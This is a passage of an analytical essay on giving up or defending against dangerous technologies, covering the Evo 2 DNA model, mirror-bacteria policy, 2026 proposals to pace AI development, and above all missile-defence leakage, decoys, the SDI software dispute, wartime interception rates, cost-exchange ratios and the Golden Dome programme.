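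*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) treats vulnerability as a matter of degree that changes with technology and institutions. It also explains why it is hard to give up only the dangerous part of a science. When the Arc Institute trained Evo 2, an AI model of DNA sequences, it left out viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells. The model then performed very badly at generating human viruses. But anyone could download it and train it further on the missing data, and companies developing gene therapies have a good commercial reason to do so. Nielsen concludes that a deep understanding of nature can always serve both good and harmful purposes.

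Nielsen would rather make the world harder to damage, and compares this to fire safety. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer materials and fire detection. Nobody tried to invent a match that could not start a harmful fire. Even this approach uses surveillance, which gives the watchers power over the people they watch. Encryption might limit that power, for example by letting a company check a DNA order for dangerous sequences without seeing the rest of the order. Nielsen admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system this way.

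### Mirror bacteria

Many scientists now recommend giving up the creation of mirror bacteria. Molecules such as DNA and proteins can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. None exists, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, knows of no group trying to make one.

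Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because existing defences depend on the shapes of molecules. Ireland explains that human antibodies would not work against them, and antibiotics might not either. The viruses and single-celled predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise mirror bacteria. Crops, livestock and wild animals could be just as exposed as people. Doctors might find drugs that saved some patients, but they could not treat whole forests and oceans.

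In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror organisms in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody create them, even with built-in safeguards, unless strong evidence showed that they were not exceptionally dangerous. One of the scientists, the biologist Kate Adamala, had already abandoned her own attempt to build a mirror cell. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how researchers in other countries took up the issue after the warning.

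Mirror life is an unusually favourable case for relinquishment. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that the technology is 10 to 30 years away, so there is time to agree on rules. The main medical benefits are likely to come from individual mirror molecules, which can last longer in the body as drugs, rather than from whole organisms. Researchers could therefore give up the organisms and keep most of the benefits, whereas the technologies Joy wrote about had no such clear dividing line.

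Even with mirror life, scientists have not settled where research should stop. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group of experts on the subject, warned in late 2025 that other research could make mirror life possible. Some biologists make mirror molecules, others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, and somebody could eventually combine the two. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board noted that laboratories had already made enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and that further progress could let more people try to make a complete mirror organism.

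Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists are campaigning for a ban or heavy restrictions on mirror-life research. Others disagree about whether a ban is justified yet. In the summer of 2026 the White House barred federal funding for the research as part of a wider policy on dangerous pathogens. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, no government had yet banned the research by law, and Congress would need to approve American rules for privately funded work.

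The American policy also shows how a ban can affect research it was not aimed at. According to the same article, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said that the policy could be too loose or too strict.

*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection could give an early warning or help inspectors enforce a ban, but it would not stop bacteria that were already spreading.

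### Proposals to pace AI development

In AI, the main proposals of 2026 aim to slow development without giving it up. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the companies shape the rules in their own favour. Later in November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, a rival company,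 suggested agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could pass only after showing they had adequate safeguards. They proposed to measure ability by how well a model predicts text, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it.

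## How many attacking weapons get through

The value of a shield against existing weapons that their owners refuse to give up depends first on what share of them gets through. Missile defence offers the most evidence, including forty years of argument about its technology, a series of flight tests and the results of several wars.

### The arithmetic of leakage

A defence that stops 99 per cent of 10,000 warheads lets 100 through. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculated in 1984 that as many as 60 million Americans could die if 5 per cent of attacking weapons got through, according to Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars*.

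If a defence stops each warhead with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of N warheads gets through is pᴺ. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 1,000 warheads, the defence needs

p = 0.9^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.9999,

so it can afford to miss only about one warhead in 10,000.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number getting through, of 1,000 | Chance that none of 1,000 gets through | Chance that none of 10 gets through |
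|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | practically zero | 35% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 99.9% |

A defence that would be hopeless as a complete shield against a superpower could therefore do well against a country with ten missiles.

SDI's designers relied on layers, and three independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of what reaches them let through only ten of 10,000 warheads. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that something disables all three layers at once, such as a software error or an unforeseen type of decoy. The expected number getting through is then

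0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 10 ≈ 510.

In 19 wars out of 20, about ten warheads would arrive, and in the twentieth all 10,000 would. The expected number arriving is therefore about 510. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 501. Halving the chance that all the layers fail together would instead reduce it to about 260.

The same problem limits the benefit of firing several interceptors at one missile. The Spectator put the chance that a single Israeli interceptor hits a ballistic missile at 85 to 90 per cent, and the chance that at least one of two hits at more than 97 per cent. The second figure assumes the interceptors fail independently. If the first misses because it steered towards a decoy, the second will probably miss for the same reason.

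### Countermeasures in each phase of flight

An attacker's most effective countermeasure during the boost phase is to shorten it. In the talk *Golden Dome*, Lamb (2026), who chaired the American Physical Society's latest study, allows a defender 30 seconds to detect a launch, 15 to calculate the missile's path, and 30 to decide whether it is an attack or something harmless, such as a satellite launch. Interceptors therefore take off after 75 seconds. A North Korean Hwasong-18 missile aimed at Seattle burns for 158 seconds, which leaves them 83 seconds to reach it. A missile fired from a submarine may need to burn for only 100 seconds, which leaves 25. Even an interceptor that flew at five kilometres a second from the start could travel only 125 kilometres in that time.

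Engineers in the 1980s had already designed long-range missiles that would burn out in a minute or less, before such interceptors had taken off. Lasers need no flight time, but they have to heat one spot on the missile long enough to damage it. Garwin pointed out that a rotating missile would spread the heat around its body. An attacker could also launch many missiles together, add cheap decoy rockets, or put "space mines" in orbit beside the defender's satellites, ready to explode on command.

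The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by a panel that advised the SDI office on computing, noted that countermeasures such as fast-burning engines and decoys reduce the useful payload a missile can carry. A defence that leads an attacker to adopt them can therefore reduce the number of warheads in an attack without intercepting any.

#### Why warheads and decoys look alike in space

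The midcourse phase causes the most trouble, because objects in space do not reveal their mass by the way they move. In air, drag slows an object at the rate

a = ρv²CA / 2m,

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the object's speed, A is its frontal area, m is its mass, and C depends on its shape. A balloon has a large area for its mass, so it slows quickly, while a dense warhead keeps going. In space ρ is almost zero, so the two keep pace.

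Sensors therefore have to judge objects by their temperature, how strongly they reflect radar, and how they spin or tumble. An attacker can change all three. The American Physical Society describes balloons of aluminium-coated plastic that look like warheads to both radar and infrared sensors. The attacker can also disguise the warhead as a decoy by putting it inside a balloon and releasing it among empty balloons with different shapes, coatings and temperatures. The defender then has no standard appearance to look for. Garwin also suggested tying a balloon to the warhead with a 20-metre cord, so that an interceptor homing on the pair might hit the balloon.

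The American interceptor's infrared sensor first detects these objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot resolve their shapes until the last few seconds.

Suppose that ten missiles each carry one warhead and nine perfect decoys, and that the defender has 44 interceptors, the number the United States keeps in Alaska and California. Even if every interceptor hit a different object, they would destroy only 44 of the 100 objects. On average, they would destroy 4.4 warheads and 5.6 would get through. In practice, the operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object, so they could target only about ten objects, probably including just one warhead.

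Better sensors might help. In 2012 a National Academies study proposed using several high-frequency radars and infrared sensors to watch the objects for most of their flight and send the data to the interceptor. The Pentagon chose to improve its existing system step by step instead. But an attacker could blind some of the radars. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, which would absorb and bend radar signals, though higher frequencies would get through it better.

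In the terminal phase, drag finally exposes the decoys, but an attacker can send more warheads at one city than the nearby interceptors can handle, or use warheads that manoeuvre as they fall. Garwin noted that the Soviet Union could also send cruise missiles underneath a ballistic missile shield.

### The dispute over software

Computers would have had to run this battle with very little human help. On 28 June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist with more than eight years' experience of software for military aircraft, resigned from the panel advising the SDI office on this problem. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a set of eight short essays, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software.

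Parnas's argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold 15, because a small change in the load causes a small change in the stress. But in a program, one unusual input can trigger a sequence of instructions that has never run before, and a large program has far too many possible sequences to test them all. Programmers make software reliable largely by putting it into use and correcting the errors that appear. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

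SDI's programmers would not have had this opportunity, for four reasons:

- They would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack.
- They could not predict which satellites and communication links would survive the start of the battle.
- They could not test the whole system under realistic conditions.
- The battle would be over before they could correct anything.

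Parnas concluded that "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system". *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American that December, also suggested that reliable software for such a system might be impossible.

In *Computing for SDI*, a July 1985 note in the SAILDART archive, the computer scientist John McCarthy objected that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that large programs must contain errors. But a mathematical proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification describes the wrong decoys, a correct program will still shoot at the wrong objects.

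The rest of the panel, which called itself the Eastport Study Group, reported in December. It agreed that the software was the "paramount strategic defense problem". It criticised contractors who had designed the satellites and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later, at less than 5 per cent of the total cost. But it thought programmers could write the software if the system were structured differently.

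The panel proposed dividing the satellites into small battle groups that could fight largely on their own. Central commanders would keep overall authority, but the groups would not need to share a complete, constantly updated list of every object in the sky. Two groups would sometimes shoot at the same target, but the panel found that tight coordination to prevent this would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. With this design, engineers could test one group thoroughly and work out from the results how the whole system would perform. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* similarly argued that many small programs would be less likely to fail catastrophically than a single large one.

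The panel conceded that nobody could hold a full-scale test short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of the force to work, because a fault in one missile does not usually cause a fault in another.

Decentralisation answers part of Parnas's objection. It makes the program simpler and limits the damage when one computer breaks down. But the groups could still fail together, because they would probably run the same software and rely on the same assumptions about Soviet weapons. A decoy that fooled one group could fool them all, which is the common failure that raised the expected leakage from ten warheads to 510. The 20 per cent also matters for a shield over cities. If coordination increases interceptions from 75 in 100 to 90, doing without it raises leakage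 from 10 per cent to 25.

The two sides also judged the software by different standards. Parnas used Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which required extremely high confidence. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and valued them mainly for making Soviet planners less certain of success. When critics complained about this emphasis on deterrence, panel members Cohen and Seitz (1986) replied in *Star Wars Software* that the report dealt only with technical and management questions. But the purpose determines how reliable the software must be. A program that will probably work might be reliable enough to worry an attacker, but not enough to justify giving up the threat of retaliation.

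### The 1987 study of beam weapons

After an 18-month review, a 17-member American Physical Society panel reported in 1987 that every beam weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement. The panel also called the ability of a space-based defence to survive an attack "highly questionable".

The main objection to the study was that it had examined the wrong weapons. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Holmes (1987) accepted most of the study's physics but pointed out that it covered only lasers, particle beams and microwaves. The first SDI weapons, planned for the 1990s, were rockets that would destroy missiles by colliding with them, and the study did not assess these. Holmes added that the panel had not seriously analysed Soviet countermeasures or military tactics, so it had no basis for judging whether satellites would survive.

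Holmes was right about the scope of the study, and the SDI office did turn to interceptor rockets that collide with their targets. But supporters had been interested in beams partly because rockets are slow. A laser beam crosses 1,000 kilometres in about three thousandths of a second, while a rocket travelling at five kilometres a second takes more than three minutes, longer than many missiles burn. Choosing rockets avoided the need for much more powerful lasers but made the shield more vulnerable to fast-burning missiles. Neither the study nor Holmes's objection showed whether SDI's first phase would work.

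### Tests against long-range missiles

Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system that now defends the continental United States against long-range missiles, fires a rocket that releases a "kill vehicle" to collide with the warhead in space. It destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and early 2025. With so few tests, its true success rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

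Suppose each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting and they fail independently. Four interceptors would then have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.45⁴) of destroying a single warhead. With 40 interceptors, four per warhead, the chance of stopping all of ten warheads would be about two in three (0.96¹⁰). This assumes there are no decoys.

It also assumes that war would be as favourable as the tests, which followed a script. In every successful test, the organisers chose a time when the Sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. They made any decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to tell them apart by that difference. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none involved several missiles at once. By contrast, the Navy flew its Trident II missile dozens of times before deploying it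 in 1990 and still tests it about five times a year.

Engineers have good reasons to begin with easy tests, and early failures can teach them a lot. But the system has been on duty since 2004 and still has not progressed to hard tests. Each test costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and officials want successes partly because they hope these will deter potential enemies.

The Pentagon's testing office concluded that the system, with all its planned sensors, can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society judges that no American system has proved effective against realistic long-range threats. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, disputed this conclusion when the physicists first published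 it. Much of the disagreement depends on which threats count as realistic. The physicists assume that a country able to build an intercontinental missile can also build good decoys, and American intelligence agencies made a similar assumption in 1999.

In a separate test in November 2020, a Navy ship near Hawaii destroyed a target missile of intercontinental range. The crew had to move the ship into a better position first, and the interceptor had to steer harder than in any earlier test.

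### Interception rates in war

Combat provides more realistic evidence than tests, but most of the figures come from governments at war, and they do not all measure the same thing. Iron Dome, the Israeli system that stops short-range rockets, reportedly disables 80 to 90 per cent of the rockets it engages. It engages only about half of the rockets launched at the area it protects, so it disables about 40 to 45 per cent of the total.

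#### Patriot, 1991

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush announced that the American Patriot system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles it had engaged. The Army claimed success rates of 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent in Israel, but later reduced these to 70 and 40 per cent. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, told a House committee in April 1992 that the true rate could be far below 10 per cent, and possibly zero. A congressional investigation found little evidence that Patriot had hit more than a few Scuds, and even those hits were in doubt. Lamb thinks there is no clear evidence of a single success.

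Patriot was designed to shoot down aircraft and the Army rushed it to the Gulf, so its performance there is little evidence of how well newer versions work. The episode does show that wartime claims can be far from the truth. Later versions have sometimes failed too. In November 2017 a Saudi battery fired five Patriot interceptors at a missile from Yemen, but the missile's warhead flew past them and exploded at Riyadh's airport.

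#### Ukraine

Ukraine's air force regularly publishes its own counts of the Russian missiles and drones launched and shot down in large attacks. It has generally reported much lower success against ballistic missiles than against drones and cruise missiles. These national figures reflect both how well the interceptors work and how few there are, because many Russian missiles are aimed at places that no suitable battery covers.

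#### The Iranian attacks of 2024 and 2025

On 13 April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with drones and cruise missiles. Iran gave advance warning, so Israel, the United States and three other countries had time to prepare. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the 60 or so that continued, about ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed some way off. The American Physical Society cites an outside estimate that the defenders intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the incoming missiles. Counting the failed missiles as successes for the defence would raise the figure to between 80 and 90 per cent.

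Even the number of missiles launched can be uncertain. Iran claimed to have launched 200 missiles in a second attack, in October 2024, but Israel counted about 180. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that the other 20 may have failed too early to count as an attack on Israel.

Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war in June 2025. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* gives interception rates of 86 per cent for ballistic missiles and more than 99 per cent for drones. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles, according to CTech's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict*. *The Israel–Iran War*, a study from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, estimates that 59 to 64 of them struck Israel. If a quarter of the missiles malfunctioned,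 the defence stopped about 85 per cent of the rest, which is close to the ministry's figure. The malfunction rate is an assumption, however, so this match is weaker evidence for the ministry's figure than it appears.

The average also doesn't show how leakage changed during the war. Ynet's *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war* reports an American think tank's estimate that leakage doubled, from 8 per cent in the first six days to 16 per cent in the second half. Iran was firing fewer missiles by then, so the size of its attacks alone cannot explain the increase. Iran may have learned where and when to aim, or Israel may have begun to save interceptors.

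#### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Lappin's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* reports that in March the Israeli military claimed to have intercepted 92 per cent of more than 400 missiles. Many of the missiles carried cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles* quotes the defence analyst Federico Borsari, who warned that Israel had published only "fragmentary data". Israeli statements up to 27 March listed nine hits by single warheads and 30 cases of cluster warheads.

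These numbers are at least consistent. If all 39 cases count as leakage and make up 8 per cent of the missiles Iran had fired, the total was about 490. Armstrong (2026), in *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*, reports 20 deaths in Israel at a rate of 4.1 per hundred missiles, which also implies about 490.

The United Arab Emirates claimed even better results, saying it had intercepted 99 per cent of missiles and 94 per cent of drones by 10 March. It reported 1,835 drone attacks in all, so a rate of 94 per cent would still let about 110 through. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that Bahrain and Saudi Arabia have shared numbers of interceptions, but calculating a rate also requires the number of launches.

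American and Iranian sources gave conflicting accounts after Iran attacked American bases in Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan in June. The Israeli news site Walla reported that, according to an American official, the defenders had intercepted almost all the missiles and drones. The same day it quoted an Iranian military source who said that missiles had penetrated the defences and that the operation had achieved about 70 per cent of its aims.

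In July an unnamed American official told Turse that Iran was getting through U.S. air defenses with a mixture of drones and advanced ballistic missiles (*Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, 2026). Attacks in Jordan on 17 and 18 July killed three American soldiers. Interceptors were running short, and the official said that American forces were deliberately letting some missiles pass if they seemed unlikely to kill Americans. US Central Command declined to say how many attacks there had been. When defenders choose to let some missiles through, the share that gets through depends on their supplies and priorities as well as their technology.

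### Why success against conventional missiles does not settle the nuclear case

The Israeli figures should be treated with caution, but they show that a modern defence can stop most medium-range ballistic missiles over a small country for several weeks. They are also evidence against the claim that one missile cannot hit another in a real war. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* states that these interceptions are not evidence that a national American shield would work. The reasons concern both how much damage each missile does and how hard it is to stop.

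About 60 missiles reached Israel in June 2025, in a campaign that killed 28 civilians, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank. Lamb estimates that nine or ten small, ten-kiloton nuclear weapons could kill or injure half of Israel's population. An 86 per cent success rate saved many lives against conventional explosives, but at the same rate, about eight of 60 nuclear warheads would get through.

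A defender against conventional missiles can also ignore those that are going to miss. This is much less practical against nuclear warheads, which can contaminate a large area even if they miss. Lamb estimates that a ten-kiloton explosion at ground level would contaminate 8,000 square kilometres, more than four times the combined area of all Israel's cities and towns.

Long-range missiles are also harder to intercept because they are faster. An intercontinental missile travels at about seven kilometres a second, compared with three for Iran's medium-range missiles. Several of the systems that protect Israel work inside the atmosphere, where drag removes light decoys. Arrow 3 is an important exception because, as INSS's *The Israel–Iran War* explains, it hits missiles in space. Its successes are good evidence that such collisions are possible in combat. They would also show that a defence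 can pick out a disguised warhead, but only if the Iranian missiles had released convincing decoys.

Israel has also been able to learn between attacks. Its engineers installed an improvement to Arrow only a week before the June 2025 war and could study the results before fighting again in 2026. A shield against a large nuclear attack would have to work the first time. In 1985, Garwin compared SDI with Star Wars, the film it was nicknamed after, telling the Los Angeles Times and other reporters that the Pentagon could not "just shoot the scene again" if the weapons failed.

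## Whether attacking costs less than defending

A defence that stops most missiles today may fail in ten years if the attacker has built many more by then. Whether the defender can keep up depends largely on what each side has to pay. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount the defender must spend to cancel one unit of the attacker's added spending:

cost-exchange ratio = cost of the added defences ÷ cost of the added weapons they cancel.

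If a new missile costs $20 million and the defender can counter it for $10 million, the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is 0.5, and the attacker gains little by building the missile. The ratio leaves out money already spent on research or on the first satellites, because it compares only the cost of the next missile with the cost of countering it. The figures that Bethe, Garwin and their colleagues used to argue against Jastrow in 1985 imply a ratio of about 20 for laser satellites.

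### Nitze's criteria

Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, made the cost ratio between attack and defense a test for SDI in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. Reagan wanted both a missile shield and deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but Soviet officials argued that a shield would force them to build more missiles. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes a private memo from a week later, in which Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, admitted that reconciling the two aims was "a difficult point in our own thinking".

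Nitze's answer was to set three conditions for deploying a defence:

- It had to work.
- It had to survive an attack on itself. Otherwise, he said, it would be a tempting target for a first strike.
- It had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning so cheap to extend that the other side had no incentive to add weapons.

If the new technologies could not meet these standards, Time quoted him as saying, "we are not about to deploy them".

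Nitze made the third condition more explicit in 1986. According to *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022), he now required that keeping the defence effective cost less than the attacker would spend on extra missiles and countermeasures together. This standard is hard to meet because a balloon decoy costs far less than a missile. Nitze later wrote that American technology could not meet it at the time, but that an unexpected breakthrough was possible and could have given the United States leverage in negotiations. Some of his opponents suspected that he really wanted to trade SDI away.

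The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that the ratio of attack to defence costs was no longer a sound reason to oppose SDI, because technology, doctrine and costs all change. It dismissed as extreme a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 per cent as much as the shield.

Whether a defense survives an attack also depends partly on cost. A 1990 Livermore study estimated that small ground-launched anti-satellite missiles would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) cites this figure but adds that the anti-satellite missiles Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study.

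### The absentee ratio

Orbiting interceptors are expensive to add because most are out of range at any given moment. An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and for nearly all of that time it is too far from any particular launch site to catch a missile whose engines are still burning. The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors that must be in orbit to keep one within reach of the site.

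A simple version takes only a few steps. Suppose a missile's engines burn for b seconds, and the defender needs d seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, which then flies at speed v. It can reach any missile within a distance

r = v × (b − d).

The interceptors within reach of the launch site therefore lie inside a circle of area πr². The whole constellation occupies a much larger area. If its orbits extend to latitude L on both sides of the equator and the interceptors spread out evenly, they cover 4πR² sin L, where R is the Earth's radius. Dividing the larger area by the smaller gives

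absentee ratio = 4R² sin L / r².

The ratio is about 1,000 if the interceptors fly at four kilometres a second, have 85 seconds to reach their targets, and follow orbits that reach 45 degrees north and south. This means that about one interceptor in 1,000 is within reach of the launch site at any moment. To stop ten missiles fired together from that site, the defender needs ten interceptors within reach at once, which requires about 10,000 in orbit, and an eleventh missile would require about 1,000 more.

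#### Faster missiles and clustered launches

Because the distance r is squared, halving an interceptor's flying time quadruples the number needed. If the defender takes 45 seconds to release an interceptor, the formula gives an absentee ratio of about 120 for a missile that burns for 289 seconds, like North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, and about 340 for one that burns for 190 seconds, as a Chinese solid-fuelled missile might. A missile that burned for only 100 seconds would raise the ratio to nearly 2,400, so ten of them would require about 24,000 interceptors.

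The defender can recover some of this time by deciding faster. Stein and colleagues considered delays of 15, 30 and 45 seconds, and 15 seconds leaves practically no time for a person to decide. A system that fast might attack a rocket carrying a satellite.

Disagreement about burn time explains much of the old dispute over Brilliant Pebbles. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller used a model like the one above and concluded that the pebbles would be cost-effective at the margin. They allowed 600 seconds to intercept an SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. Stein and colleagues estimate that the SS-18's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds, based on a space rocket derived from the missile. If the delay is 30 seconds, reducing the time from 600 seconds to 245 multiplies the number of interceptors needed by about seven. Canavan and Teller's 600 seconds included the time the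 missile takes to release its warheads, but by the time an interceptor arrives near the end of that period, nine of the ten warheads may already have been released.

An attacker can also raise the number of interceptors the defender needs by launching missiles close together in time. The American Physical Society calculates that orbital motion brings fresh interceptors into position about every 200 seconds, so the defender can treat launches at least that far apart as separate attacks.

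The number of interceptors needed also depends on the distance between launch sites. A constellation that can stop one missile can also stop another launched at the same time from the opposite side of the world, because different interceptors are in range. But the interceptors overhead must stop all the missiles launched together from one field. China's Hami field has 110 silos within about 25 kilometres of its centre. Stopping all of their missiles would take a constellation of roughly 27,000 interceptors, assuming a burn time of 190 seconds, a delay of 30 seconds, an interceptor speed of four kilometres a second, and one interceptor per missile with no spares.

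### What an orbiting defence would cost

The American Physical Society's 2025 study applied a more detailed method to North Korea. It assumed interceptors with a top speed of four kilometres a second and counted how many would be needed to guarantee that one was always in range of each missile:

| Attack | No time to decide | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
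| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These numbers are about three times what the simple formula gives, partly because the formula provides for only an average of one interceptor in range, and partly because real interceptors need time to reach full speed. The estimates are still generous to the defender because they assume that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and that the defense doesn't have to cover Alaska or cities in the northern United States. Protecting those places would require hitting the missile earlier.

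The American Physical Society assumed that each interceptor would weigh about 400 kilograms and the satellite carrying it another 200. It took prices from a 2012 National Academies study, which put hardware at $19 million to $32 million a tonne and launch at $13 million to $22 million. A constellation of 5,500 interceptors would then cost $100 billion to $180 billion to build and launch, or about $10 billion to $18 billion for each of the ten Hwasong-15s. North Korea could add an eleventh for about $20 million, if it paid what the United States paid for a Minuteman. The defense would therefore cost 500 to 900 times as much per missile as the attack, a ratio the physicists round up to 1,000.

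The figure of $20 million is probably low for a complete weapon, since a missile also needs a warhead, a launcher and a crew. But even if the complete weapon cost ten times as much, the ratio would be 50 or more.

#### Cheaper launch

Launch has become far cheaper since 2012, and supporters of orbiting interceptors often present this as the main change since the 1980s. The American Physical Society puts the price at $1,400 a kilogram on the largest version of SpaceX's Falcon rocket, between a sixteenth and a ninth of what the 2012 study assumed. But launch was only about two fifths of the total cost. Even if it were free, the hardware for the defense would still cost more than 300 times as much as the attack.

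The hardware would also have to become much cheaper. SpaceX planned to build and launch its Starlink communications satellites for about $3 million a tonne. At that price, each interceptor and its satellite would cost about $1.8 million, and the ratio would fall to about 50. The American Physical Society doubts that a military programme would achieve such savings, because the Pentagon has not yet done so when buying a whole space system, and mass-produced commercial hardware is often less reliable.

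Stein and colleagues used a price of $1.3 million per interceptor, derived from estimates for Brilliant Pebbles, and called it a best case that the United States was unlikely to achieve. The price of existing weapons supports this doubt, since the kill vehicle on one of the ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California cost about $60 million in today's money. Faster interceptors would reduce the number needed, but each would need a much heavier rocket. In Stein and colleagues' model, the constellations whose interceptors flew at eight kilometres a second had the fewest interceptors but cost the most.

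After paying for the first constellation, the defender also has to pay to replace roughly a fifth of the satellites every year, because thin air at an altitude of a few hundred kilometres drags them down.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome's current aims are narrower than the 2025 executive order's. On 17 September 2026 the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, said it was giving priority to "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning a surprise strike on US leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this was the first time a Pentagon official had publicly explained how the department planned to carry out the order.

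Guetlein described two stages. The first, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing sensors and weapons. The second, due in 2035, will add newer technologies such as directed energy (lasers and similar beam weapons) and better communications.

#### Contracts and tests

Twelve companies are competing to build the orbiting interceptors, for prizes that the Space Force expects to total $3.2 billion. All twelve passed the first of four milestones by August 2026. They tested components on the ground, including propulsion and the transfer of data from sensors to interceptors, though the requirements differed between companies. Flight tests begin in 2027, when each team must show that it can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will receive another $40 million. Reaching a chosen point is much easier than finding and hitting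 an accelerating missile.

Guetlein has not promised to build a full constellation. Defense One (2026) quotes him telling lawmakers that if the Pentagon cannot do it affordably, "we will not go into production".

Other parts of Golden Dome are further along. In July the Space Development Agency announced contracts worth up to $1.75 billion with two companies for 36 missile-tracking satellites (Dinner, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, 2026). The first large tests of the system checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details that would let outsiders judge.

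Golden Dome's funding is less certain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion in one-time funds but only $398 million through the ordinary budget. Senators on the appropriations committee objected that this approach threatened the programme. They proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget instead and asked for an independent cost estimate.

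#### Official and independent estimates

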